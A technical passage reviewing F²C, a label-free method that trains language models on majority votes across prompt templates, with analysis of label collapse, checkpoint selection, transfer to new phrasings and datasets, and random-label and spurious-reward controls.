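| WiC | 35.36 | 29.80 | 22.98 | 22.97 | 59.48 | 65.07 |

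The gains differ from Qwen's. Scores rise by 29 points on Story Cloze, compared with 11 for Qwen, but by only 4 on ANLI R1, compared with 19. On ANLI R1, answers from different templates agree much more often after training, but they are barely better than random guesses, which would score about 33.

On Winogrande, Llama seems to have collapsed into giving the same label almost every time. After training, its F1 is 66.75 and its agreement is 98.91, with almost no difference between templates. On a dataset with two equally common labels, a model that always gave the positive label would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 66.7%. Llama's agreement is even higher on Winogrande than on Story Cloze, where it gets nearly every question right.

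This reading depends on how Hejabi and colleagues computed F1 for Winogrande. If they averaged it over both labels, a constant answer would score only about 33, and Llama's score would be a real improvement. They must have used binary F1 on WiC, because averaging over both labels could not produce the majority labels' score of 1.20 there. Using binary F1 on the other two-label datasets would be natural, but they do not say whether they did.

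WSC may have a milder form of the same problem. Llama's agreement on this dataset rises by 36.5 points, its largest increase on any dataset, and its F1 reaches 54.58. A model that always gave the designated label would get the same F1 if that label were correct for about 38% of the questions. Hejabi and colleagues do not report how common each label is, so this is only a suspicion.

Even if both are collapses, F²C improves Llama's average over the other nine datasets, by 7.0 points in F1 and 11.3 in agreement. But binary F1 would then be a poor safeguard against collapse. A model that always gives the designated label scores 66.7, above Llama's starting score of 52.23, so keeping the checkpoint with the highest binary F1 can favour that model. The same rule rejects a model that always gives the other label, because that model scores zero.

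The same weakness makes Qwen's 10.55-point gain on Winogrande hard to interpret. An F1 of 65 means 65% accuracy if the model chooses both labels equally often, but only 54.5% if it chooses the designated label 80% of the time. Qwen's agreement is only 77.30, so it has not fully collapsed. Reporting accuracy, or how often the model chose each label, would settle the question for both models.

### Why label quality does not predict the final score

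On HellaSwag, the untrained Qwen model's majority labels have an F1 of 37.83, while the trained model reaches 70.28. On ANLI R2, the labels score 69.33 and the trained model 39.58. The labels were scored on questions from the official training split and the trained model on questions from the official validation split, which probably explains most of the mismatch on ANLI.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the *Adversarial NLI* dataset by showing people a passage and a target label and asking them to write a statement that an existing model would misclassify. If the model classified the statement correctly, the writer tried again, and the failed attempt went into the training split. The validation and test splits contain only statements that the model misclassified and whose labels other people had confirmed.

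In the second round, only 16.6% of the statements fooled the model, so it classified more than four fifths of the training split correctly. On that round's test split, the same type of model scored 19.3%, well below chance. The majority labels for ANLI R2 therefore come mostly from easy questions, while the trained model is scored only on hard ones. This difference explains the high label scores better than the possibility that Qwen had already seen the training questions.

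Another possible reason ANLI R1 gains so much more than the later rounds is that its writers had to fool BERT-Large, an older and weaker model than those used later. Questions that fooled BERT-Large may be well within Qwen's ability, so Qwen has more to gain on R1 from using its knowledge consistently.

Different splits are unlikely to explain the HellaSwag result. Qwen's single templates score 35.43 on the evaluation questions before training, close to the labels' 37.83 on the held-out questions, so neither set seems much easier. A better explanation is that the model could already do the task but performed poorly with these templates. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a HellaSwag score of 74.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, the base model for the instruction-tuned version. F²C's 70.28 is lower, so the training need not have taught the model anything new about how passages continue. Llama's HellaSwag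 score also rose by 15 points, from about the level of random guessing.

Even labels that are mostly wrong could bring out this ability, provided that the model cannot predict their errors. Suppose the labels are right 38% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the other three options, with no learnable pattern. Each wrong option is then the label about 21% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the right option a probability of 0.38 and each wrong one 0.21, so the right option is always the most probable. A model can therefore learn to answer far more accurately than its labels. But these errors come from the model itself, and some of them probably do follow a pattern, such as a preference for one answer position.

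If F²C repeats the vote during training, later labels can amplify an early improvement but cannot start one, because a model that only reproduces its first votes gets the same labels again. The two explanations are therefore complementary. Training on the first labels brings out some of the hidden ability, and later votes build on it.

The single clear target from the vote seems to matter, because familiarity with the answer format alone is not enough. Swarm distillation also raises the probability of the offered answers, but it left Qwen's F1 on HellaSwag at 34.92.

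*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), a study of HellaSwag's validity, points to another possibility. The dataset's creators took real text and generated the wrong endings, so a model might find the right ending from grammar or plausibility without reading the passage. Training might have strengthened this shortcut. This explanation is weaker, because the loss favours the shortcut only if the votes already do. Removing the passages and scoring the trained model again would test it. Measuring the quality of the majority labels at several points during training would test the effect of repeated voting. Hejabi and colleagues measured that quality only for the untrained model.

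### How label-free the procedure is

F²C's loss doesn't use correct answers, but the reported results depend on them because Hejabi and colleagues chose checkpoints by F1 on labelled validation questions. They argue that F1 drops when the model overfits to particular prompts or when majority answers diverge from correct ones. Detecting the second problem requires labels, so someone without them couldn't use this safeguard.

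The labelled validation sets are fairly large. Seven of the eleven have 1,000 questions, and HellaSwag's has 600. Story Cloze has more labelled validation questions (1,000) than unlabelled training questions (871).

Using these labels to pick a checkpoint can prevent a large drop in accuracy, as it did for swarm distillation on WSC. But the labels do not teach the model the task directly. Picking one of ten checkpoints, for example, conveys at most about three bits, far too little to specify answers to new questions.

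The WiC results suggest that the choice of checkpoint protected F²C in the same way. Nearly all the majority labels in WiC are "different sense", so prolonged training on them should push F1 towards zero. But F1 fell only from 11.45 to 9.99, and agreement rose by two points, most likely because validation F1 peaked early, before training had changed the model much. The small drops on WiC and WSC are therefore weak evidence of how F²C handles wrong majorities when there are no labels for deciding when to stop training.

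The hand-picked settings of the loss raise a similar concern, because Hejabi and colleagues do not say how they compared configurations. If they used validation F1, labels influenced the results a second time. It is somewhat reassuring that Llama's F1 rose on nine of the ten datasets where it used the same settings as Qwen. Settings that work for one model would probably work for another, at least on the same task.

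Two comparisons would show how much the labels contributed. One is to choose checkpoints by Fleiss' kappa, which needs no labels and came close to the best choice on most datasets when Zhou and colleagues tried it. The other is to train the model on the labelled validation questions in the ordinary way. If training directly on the 1,000 labels improves the model more, that would be the better use of them. Hejabi and colleagues report neither comparison and leave combining F²C with a small amount of supervision to future work.

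### Hidden states after training

F²C makes the model's hidden states more similar across templates. Hejabi and colleagues checked for collapse by measuring how far a question's average state lies from the centre of its label's group and how far apart the centres are. The next table gives these distances, each calculated as one minus the cosine similarity.

| Dataset | Distance to own centre, before | After | Distance between centres, before | After | Change in F1 |
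|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 0.027 | +19.20 |
| ANLI R2 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.024 | +7.27 |
| ANLI R3 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.017 | +4.75 |
| RTE | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.032 | +3.65 |
| HellaSwag | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.004 | +34.85 |
| Story Cloze | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.004 | 0.005 | +10.97 |
| Winogrande | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +10.55 |
| WSC | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.71 |
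| WiC | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.002 | −1.46 |

The label groups remain distinct on RTE and the three ANLI rounds, but the increase in their separation does not reliably predict the gain in F1. A rough measure of separation is the distance between the groups' centres divided by the distance from a question to its own group's centre. This ratio rises by about two thirds on ANLI R3, where F1 rises by less than five points, and by about a quarter on ANLI R1, where F1 rises by 19.

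On HellaSwag, Story Cloze and Winogrande, the distance to the centre more than doubles. Grouping by label means little on these multiple-choice tasks, but the increase is evidence against collapse, since a model that ignored the question would produce more similar states for different questions. The increase may mean that the model represents the particular answer it is about to give more distinctly. For Qwen on Winogrande, this makes a real improvement more plausible, though it doesn't show how much of the F1 gain is real. There are no such measurements for Llama, where the suspicion of collapse is stronger.

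On WSC and WiC, all the distances are unchanged to three decimal places. This is consistent with the selected checkpoints coming from early in training, when the model had learned little from its unreliable labels.

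## Do the gains reach phrasings not used in training?

F²C's main results come from the templates it was trained on, but users write their own prompts, which can differ from those templates a little or a lot. The examples below use the passage about Maria, who sold her bicycle to a neighbour last spring.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Another template from the same pool | {passage} Can we infer that "Maria once owned a bicycle"? Yes or no? |
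| A free paraphrase or noisy rewording | maria sold her bike to the nieghbour in spring so she must of had one at some point, yes or no |
| A different answer format | {passage} What vehicle must Maria once have owned? |

Hejabi and colleagues tested F²C only on new templates from the same pool. Other researchers have tested free paraphrases and new answer formats, but trained on correct answers. Their results are still relevant because a majority vote can at best produce the correct answer. If training on correct answers does not carry over to a new kind of prompt, training on majority answers probably won't either.

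### New templates from the same pool

Hejabi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the three ANLI rounds, which have 15 templates each, and on RTE, which has ten. For each ANLI round, they set aside the last five templates for evaluation and trained on the first five, then on the first ten. For RTE, they trained on the first five and evaluated on the other five. They plot the scores as curves and describe the trends in words.

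| Dataset | Training templates, none of them in the test | Training templates, test ones included | Trend on the five test templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 | 5, 10 | 15 | Steady rise, the largest of the four |
| ANLI R2 | 5, 10 | 15 | Moderate rise at each step |
| ANLI R3 | 5, 10 | 15 | Small fall at 10, rise at 15 |
| RTE | 5 | 10 | Already strong at 5, higher with more |

Training on some of the templates improved F1 and agreement on the others, so the gains from F²C are not limited to the prompts used in training. The evidence that more templates help is weaker than it looks from the curves. The 15-template point on ANLI is an upper bound rather than a held-out result, because by then the model has trained on the five test templates. The same is true of any point above five templates on RTE. That leaves only the step from five to ten templates on ANLI, where scores rose on two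 of the three rounds and fell slightly on the other. Scores on that round recovered only after the test templates were included in training.

Where more templates help, it is probably because the model practices on more wordings, not because the majority labels improve. If the correlation between templates is about 0.4, as the two-label datasets suggest, five templates are worth 1.9 independent votes, ten are worth 2.2 and 15 are worth 2.3, so the vote hardly improves after the first five.

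Hejabi and colleagues tried one split per dataset, and the choice of split could matter a lot. On ANLI R1, the untrained model's F1 has a standard deviation of 13.97 points across the 15 templates. The average of five templates drawn at random would typically differ from the average of all 15 by

(13.97 / √5) × √(10/14) ≈ 5.3 points

Templates that start low also have more room to improve, so testing on a different five could show a larger or smaller gain. The shaded bands around the curves show the spread across the five test templates, not how much the result would change with another split. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would be an easy way to measure that.

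It is also unclear how new the test templates are. A template that offers the same answer words as a training template is an easier test than one with unfamiliar words. Hejabi and colleagues also do not specify which templates they used when choosing the checkpoint by validation F1. If they used all of them, the test templates influenced the choice of model.

All four datasets are entailment tasks, so the result may not hold for other tasks, such as choosing the end of a story. Transfer across datasets gives some indirect evidence that the gains reach new phrasings, since both the templates and the questions change.

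Zhou and colleagues had earlier varied the number of templates used in swarm distillation. They trained T0-3B separately on random subsets of COPA's eight templates and ANLI R2's 15, and found that ensemble accuracy levelled off at about four templates. This does not show that four templates are enough for a model to handle new ones, because they name no held-out set and do not specify which templates formed the ensemble. If the ensemble was the sampled subset, the model had trained on every template used for scoring, and larger subsets also had the advantage of a larger ensemble. If it was all the templates, the score mixes templates the model trained on with ones it did not.

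The COPA curve is also weak evidence about agreement between templates, because the self-distillation control made nearly the same gain on COPA. The ANLI R2 curve is more informative, though it starts near chance and rises only slightly.

A plateau at four templates would be consistent with the rise that Hejabi and colleagues saw on ANLI R2 between five and ten templates. This is because averaging the predictions of many templates hides the failures of a few, while averaging the scores of individual templates counts every failure.

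### Free paraphrases and noisy rewordings

Hejabi and colleagues did not test typos, word substitutions, translated prompts or heavy formatting noise. The nearest label-free evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who tried swarm distillation on paraphrased requests. It made the answers slightly more consistent but worse on average. Their training did not use a vote, so it is still unclear how well majority-vote training would carry over to free paraphrases.

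Training on correct answers brings only modest gains on new paraphrases. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write one paraphrase of every question. He then gave all three wordings to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the answer options in eight different orders. He kept the questions that the model answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the wordings but not all three, which was about a third of the total (10,274 of 31,610).

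Choi fine-tuned three small models on 70% of these questions. He trained each model to restate the question, write its own paraphrase, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. His consistency score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question, averaged over questions. The table converts the scores back to standard deviations in percentage points, so lower numbers mean more consistency.

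| Model and subset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
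| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The large improvements for Llama are probably exaggerated. Choi chose the questions because this same model answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. This selection does not bias the results for the other two models, whose spread fell by at most two points. Mistral's spread rose on mathematics, but so did its accuracy, and a model that is right 40% of the time has more room to vary than one that is right 34%.

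It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from training, because Choi tested the fine-tuned models with a prompt that told them to paraphrase the question first, and the untrained models with an ordinary prompt. The paraphrasing prompt alone might have made an untrained model more consistent, but he reports no results for untrained models with that prompt.

The test wordings are new to the model, but they come from the same two paraphrasers as the training wordings. A model could learn to handle the style of Gemini and Claude and still do poorly on a hurried message from a person. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has a better test design. It uses eight paraphrases of each question from each of several models, and counts a question as robustly correct only if every paraphrase that keeps the meaning gets a correct answer. Training on one paraphraser's wordings and testing on another's would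 show how much the style matters.

The evidence on noise is somewhat better. As Hejabi and colleagues describe it, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on paraphrased instructions with correct outputs, using a contrastive loss to make its hidden states more similar for instructions with the same meaning. They then tested it on changes absent from training, including typos, substituted words, random text at the end of the instruction and paraphrases in other languages. Average accuracy was 2.5% higher than with ordinary instruction tuning. So training on clean paraphrases can help with noise, at least when it uses correct answers and a contrastive loss.

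I expect label-free training to do no better than this on free rewordings, especially since the vote itself may be worse.

Following the majority across unfamiliar wordings can work much worse than using one familiar wording. The models in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. One model's success rate was 32.4 points lower when it followed the consensus of several paraphrases that didn't include the training instruction than when it was given the training instruction. Training on paraphrases made the movements differ less between wordings, and following the consensus then made no measurable difference.

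### Different answer formats

Liu and colleagues tested the largest change, from multiple choice to true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They started from six multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 11,842 items that still make sense without their answer options, and had language models write three paraphrases of each item in every format. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. They kept all versions of an item together in either the training set or the test set, so the model did not train on any version of a test item.

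They then fine-tuned GLM4-9B on correct answers. One version of the training data had every item in all four formats. Another had a random 30% of the items in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. A control had the same number of training examples as the 30% version, all multiple choice. The table shows the percentage of test items solved.

| Training data | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open | All four |
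|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of items in four formats | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
| All items in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

Of these runs, only the multiple-choice control tests formats absent from training, and almost none of the gain carried over to them. The model improved by 5.5 points on multiple choice but by only 0.9 on true/false questions. It got 2.2 points worse at filling in blanks and did not change on open questions. The pattern was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from solving 6.7% of items in all four formats to 6.8% after multiple-choice training and 13.4% after training on all formats.

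This is discouraging for label-free training on a single format. If every majority vote were right, CCE on multiple-choice prompts would train towards the same answers as this control. The comparison isn't exact because F²C's templates also vary the answer words, which might help a little. But it would be surprising if training on noisier targets carried over to open questions when training on correct ones did not.

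Adding a few examples of the other formats helps much more. With only 10% of the items converted to all four formats, GLM4-9B solved 16.2% of the test items in every format, achieving more than half of the gain from converting all of them. The benefit is much smaller outside Liu and colleagues' data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks, training on all four formats raised accuracy by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false questions. Using a larger model helped more than training, as the untrained GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of the items in all four formats, compared with 19.6% for the fully trained 9B model.

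A label-free version could take the vote on multiple-choice prompts, whose answers are easy to compare, and use the winning option as the target for the open and true/false versions of the same item. None of these studies tested this. Liu and colleagues count an item as solved when the model answers at least two of its three paraphrases correctly, so their scores indicate how often the vote would give a correct target. The untrained GLM4-9B solves 47.7% of the multiple-choice items by this rule. On the rest, the vote would produce either a wrong target or none.

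## Do the gains reach other datasets and domains?

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with F²C separately on each of eight datasets and evaluated each trained model on the other ten, giving 80 source-target pairs. Each target had new questions and templates, and often a new task. Compared with the untrained model, mean F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement in 64, while the σ of F1 fell in 66. Averaged over all pairs, F1 rose by 7.61 points and agreement by 7.49, and σ fell by 2.94.

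For the same mix of targets, training on each target's own questions raises F1 by 8.57 points and agreement by 11.26. A model trained on a different dataset gets nearly nine tenths of the F1 gain but only two thirds of the agreement gain.

The next table gives the averages for each source. For comparison, the fifth column shows the average F1 gain on the same ten targets when the model trains on each target's own questions.

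| Source | Training questions | F1 of majority labels | F1 gain on the other ten | F1 gain from the targets' own questions | P_o gain | Fall in σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 300 | 92.78 | 11.84 | 8.92 | 7.35 | 3.08 |
| Story Cloze | 871 | 89.18 | 11.18 | 8.73 | 7.27 | 2.90 |
| ANLI R1 | 10,000 | 66.89 | 9.43 | 7.91 | 8.73 | 3.65 |
| RTE | 1,488 | 83.10 | 8.08 | 9.46 | 5.94 | 3.26 |
| Winogrande | 10,000 | 57.60 | 7.82 | 8.77 | 8.88 | 3.84 |
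| ANLI R2 | 10,000 | 69.33 | 5.54 | 9.10 | 6.89 | 2.17 |
| ANLI R3 | 10,000 | 59.34 | 4.21 | 9.35 | 6.80 | 2.23 |
| HellaSwag | 10,000 | 37.83 | 2.81 | 6.34 | 8.07 | 2.41 |

Training on 300 unlabelled COPA questions improved the other ten datasets more, on average, than training on those datasets themselves. The same was true of training on Story Cloze or ANLI R1. Part of the reason is that training on a dataset's own questions fails when its majority labels are bad. F1 on WSC and WiC fell when the model trained on their own questions, but rose on both after training on any of six other datasets.

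HellaSwag, by contrast, gives the largest gain when the model is both trained and tested on it (34.85 points), but it is the worst dataset to train on for F1 on other datasets. It is still the third-best for agreement. After training on HellaSwag, the model answered more consistently on other datasets but wasn't right much more often.

### Transfer within a task and across tasks

The eleven datasets cover four kinds of task: entailment (ANLI, CB and RTE), choosing a continuation (COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze), working out what a word refers to (WSC and Winogrande), and word sense (WiC). Source and target belong to the same kind in 23 of the 80 pairs and to different kinds in the other 57.

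The gains carry over between tasks. Training on six of the source datasets raised F1 on all ten of their targets, and the only six failures came from training on ANLI R3 and HellaSwag, with three each. F1 therefore rose in at least 51 of the 57 pairs whose source and target are different tasks, even if all six failures were among them. By the same reasoning, agreement rose in at least 41 of the 57.

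Winogrande gives the cleanest estimate of the gains across tasks, because WSC is its only target of the same kind. Agreement on WSC starts at 74.29, so it can rise by at most 25.71 points. The other nine targets must therefore have gained at least 7.0 points of agreement on average.

If training on ANLI R1 raised F1 on its four entailment targets as much as training on their own questions does, it raised F1 on the six targets from other tasks by roughly 13 points each. That needs explaining, because it would be odd for training on entailment to help more with stories and word senses than with entailment.

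### A warning about WiC

Much of the average F1 gain may come from WiC, without the model getting any better at word senses. The untrained model almost never answers "same sense", which gives it an F1 of 11.45. If training on another dataset merely led it to answer "same sense" for a random half of the questions, its F1 would rise to about 50. This 39-point gain would add 3.9 points to a source's average over ten targets, about half of the overall average gain of 7.61.

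The agreement results fit this suspicion. Using both answers more evenly could lower agreement on WiC while raising F1, and Hejabi and colleagues report small or mixed changes in agreement on WiC and WSC. Accuracy on WiC would show whether the model had learned anything useful, because random answers and a constant answer both score 50%.

### What the study leaves out

CB, WSC and WiC appear only as targets, because Hejabi and colleagues dropped them as sources after F²C performed poorly on them in the main experiment. That was reasonable for studying how successful training transfers, but the resulting average overstates the gain someone without labels should expect, since they cannot tell a good source from a bad one. If training on these three had no effect on the other datasets, the average F1 gain over all 110 pairs would be 5.5 points, and it would be smaller if training on them lowered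 F1, which it might well have done.

All the datasets are English classification tasks, and all the templates come from one public collection. The templates for the entailment datasets resemble each other, so a new dataset does not always mean new wording. Hejabi and colleagues tested only one three-billion-parameter model and did not cover code, dialogue, tool use or other languages. They also did not run the transfer test with CCE alone or with swarm distillation, so we cannot tell whether the alignment losses help or hurt on other datasets.

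### The test with MNLI and QNLI

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller transfer test in 2022 with swarm distillation. They trained T0-3B on unlabelled questions from either MNLI, a large collection of entailment questions from many genres of text, or QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They measured ensemble accuracy on RTE and the three ANLI rounds.

| Test dataset | Accuracy before training | Change after training on MNLI | Change after training on QNLI | Change after training on its own questions |
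|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6 | +10.9 | +8.3 | +10.6 |
| ANLI R1 | 34.6 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| ANLI R2 | 33.7 | +4.8 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| ANLI R3 | 34.7 | +2.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Training on MNLI raised accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 4.5 from training on the target datasets' own questions. Training on QNLI, which is further from the target tasks, raised it by 3.1. As with F²C, the best training questions for a dataset may come from a different one.

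All six datasets in this test are forms of entailment, so its range is narrow. The test also has no self-distillation control. This matters on ANLI R2, where training on QNLI gained 1.6 points, the same as self-distillation on ANLI R2's own questions. It matters less on RTE, where self-distillation gained almost nothing.

### Two explanations for the transfer

Hejabi and colleagues favour the explanation that F²C teaches the model to ignore wording. A model that has learned to treat "Does it follow that…" and "True or false:" as the same request could apply that skill to a new task.

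The alternative is that training teaches the model to use the answer options properly, which could be called learning the answer form. Log-likelihood scoring compares only the offered answers, so accuracy doesn't improve if the model merely becomes more likely to write one of them rather than something else. But accuracy can improve a lot if the model loses a fixed preference for one option. Suppose that under some template the model favors "No" by 1.5 in log-odds, whatever the question, and that the content of the question moves the log-odds by 1 towards the correct answer. "No" then leads by 0.5 when the correct answer is "Yes" and by 2.5 when it is "No", so the model always answers "No", although it can tell the two kinds of question apart. Without the fixed preference, it would get every question right.

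Removing a model's constant preference for certain options requires no knowledge of the correct answers, because any training whose targets are spread evenly over the options penalises such a preference. If the preference differs between templates, removing it would also make the templates agree more often, so a rise in agreement does not by itself favour the first explanation.

The head-start account fits several of the transfer results. It explains how COPA could help with WiC when WiC's own questions do not, since WiC's majority labels would only strengthen the preference for "different sense". It also explains why entailment practice could help most on other tasks, if those tasks have the larger head starts. But COPA's answers are whole sentences and WiC's are mostly short words, so the benefit would carry over only if the model learned a general habit of giving content more weight than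 familiar phrases, and nobody has shown that it does.

The quality of the pseudo-labels suggests that the gains come from more than practice with the answer form. Across the eight sources, the rank correlation between the F1 of the majority labels and the F1 gain on other datasets is 0.83. If only practice with the form mattered, labels that are right 90% of the time should not help much more than labels that are right 40% of the time. But there are only eight sources, and the three with the best labels also have the fewest training questions. Longer training on the larger datasets may have fitted the model more closely to them, reducing the gains elsewhere.

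### How far random labels go

A test with random labels separates the effect of practice from the effect of information, because random labels contain no information about the correct answers. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report such a test in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. They asked Llama 3.1 base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, to judge claims as true or false. The claims were solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, answers to TruthfulQA questions, and statements about which of two chatbot responses was better (Alpaca).

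Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between a prompt without worked examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Using this method to label training questions, and fine-tuning the model on the results in rounds, recovered 62–96% of the gap between the model before fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with correct ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what kind of answer to give, though correct labels still mattered for mathematics.

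These numbers do not transfer directly to F²C, because a base model has more to learn about the form of the answer than the instruction-tuned Qwen model does. The result also failed on a fourth dataset, in which the model guesses the gender of a blog's author. Random labels did clearly worse than no examples on that dataset.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a larger training set, going from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly ten points, but the label-free methods mostly did not improve, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Generating the labels once, instead of renewing them during training, prevented the collapse. F²C may face the same risk if it repeats its votes during training, since five of its training sets have 10,000 questions.

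Their post is a reply to Wen and colleagues, whose *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label data by searching for labels that are consistent with each other. Wen and colleagues compared those labels with correct labels that had random errors added to bring them to the same accuracy. The model's own labels always worked substantially better as examples in a prompt. The benefit therefore depends on more than the share of correct labels, and a model may learn more easily from errors that fit its own understanding of the task.

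The evidence from smaller classifiers is similar. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), models trained first on unlabelled text with pseudo-labels and then on a few labelled examples. Random pseudo-labels improved the final result in 19 of 32 cases, close to the half expected by chance, while pseudo-labels from a trained model consistently did better.

These results all come from convenient datasets, with balanced labels and clear right answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that label-free methods do worse when some feature other than truth stands out in the data, and sometimes when the labels are unbalanced.

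### Spurious rewards

The most striking version of the random-label result comes from reinforcement learning. When models are trained this way on mathematics problems, they are normally rewarded for solutions with the correct final answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced that reward with progressively worse signals. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

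| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer of 64 attempts by the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

In the second row, majority voting does almost as well as correct answers, but the next two rows show that most of its gain does not depend on the majority being right. A study without the control would have credited the vote with improvements that a random choice also produces.

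Shao and colleagues trace part of the effect to this model's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it does not run. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100% would have added less than 12. The increase in code use therefore explains at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

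In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that caps how far an update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. With a cap of 20%, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so the model's common habits can gain more probability than its rare ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive bounds under which clipping provides no useful learning signal and makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not guarantee better answers.

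F²C does not use this algorithm, and random labels would affect it differently. Cross-entropy with random, evenly spread targets is lowest when the model gives every option the same probability. Training on such targets would at first remove any head start some options have, and with enough training it would also erase what the model knows. Even so, a label-free method such as F²C can improve a score by bringing out something the model already does, and whether this works depends on the model.

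Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards also helped the general Qwen2.5 models but almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models they tried. The OLMo models improved substantially only when trained with correct answers. Chen and colleagues, however, found gains from random rewards in a Llama model, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. The two groups have not settled when it occurs.

This matters for F²C because its transfer study uses only a Qwen2.5 model. F²C also improved Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the datasets it was trained on, which is some evidence that its gains are not limited to Qwen. Shao and colleagues also tested that Llama model, so it would be a natural choice for repeating the transfer study.

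Some researchers doubt that the gains from spurious rewards are as large as they look. Chen and colleagues review the objection that Qwen2.5-Math saw MATH-500 problems during its original training, so random rewards bring back memorised solutions. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training cutoff, spurious and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Hejabi and colleagues did not make that comparison either.

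A majority vote can help more than a spurious signal does. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers in response to reward messages in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Spurious messages beat the plain baseline, but messages based on the majority answer did better at almost every step.

### The missing controls

In the later version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several families of models and including spurious rewards as a control. The equivalent control for F²C would be to give each training question a random label, the same under every template, and train with CCE as usual. If F1 on other datasets still rose by several points, that part of the gain would not come from the content of the votes.

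A second control would train the model on its own answers to a single template. This involves no vote and no second wording, so it cannot teach the model that two phrasings mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues' self-distillation is similar, but it uses all the templates in turn and trains towards probabilities instead of a single answer. They also tested it only on the dataset used in training.

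The simplest check needs no training. For each template, one can average each answer word's score over many unlabelled questions and subtract that average before choosing an answer, which removes any constant bias toward particular words. If the untrained Qwen model then scored nearly as well as the F²C model on datasets with balanced labels, most of the transferred F1 would come from the answer form. This correction would be harder to apply to HellaSwag or COPA, where each question has its own answer texts.

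Until someone runs these controls, the answer form seems the better explanation for much of the F1 gain, because much of that gain remains after a complete change of task. Invariance to wording may explain more of the rise in agreement, a third of which is lost when the dataset changes. Random labels are unlikely to do as well as COPA's, given the link between label quality and transfer, but they might do as well as HellaSwag's.

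## Votes across rephrasings for reasoning and free-form answers

F²C works only for classification, because it compares the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. A mathematics problem has no such list, and a model usually writes out its reasoning before it states an answer. Several groups have extended the majority vote to such tasks by counting the answers the model writes. Most train with reinforcement learning instead of cross-entropy.

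### How a vote becomes a reward

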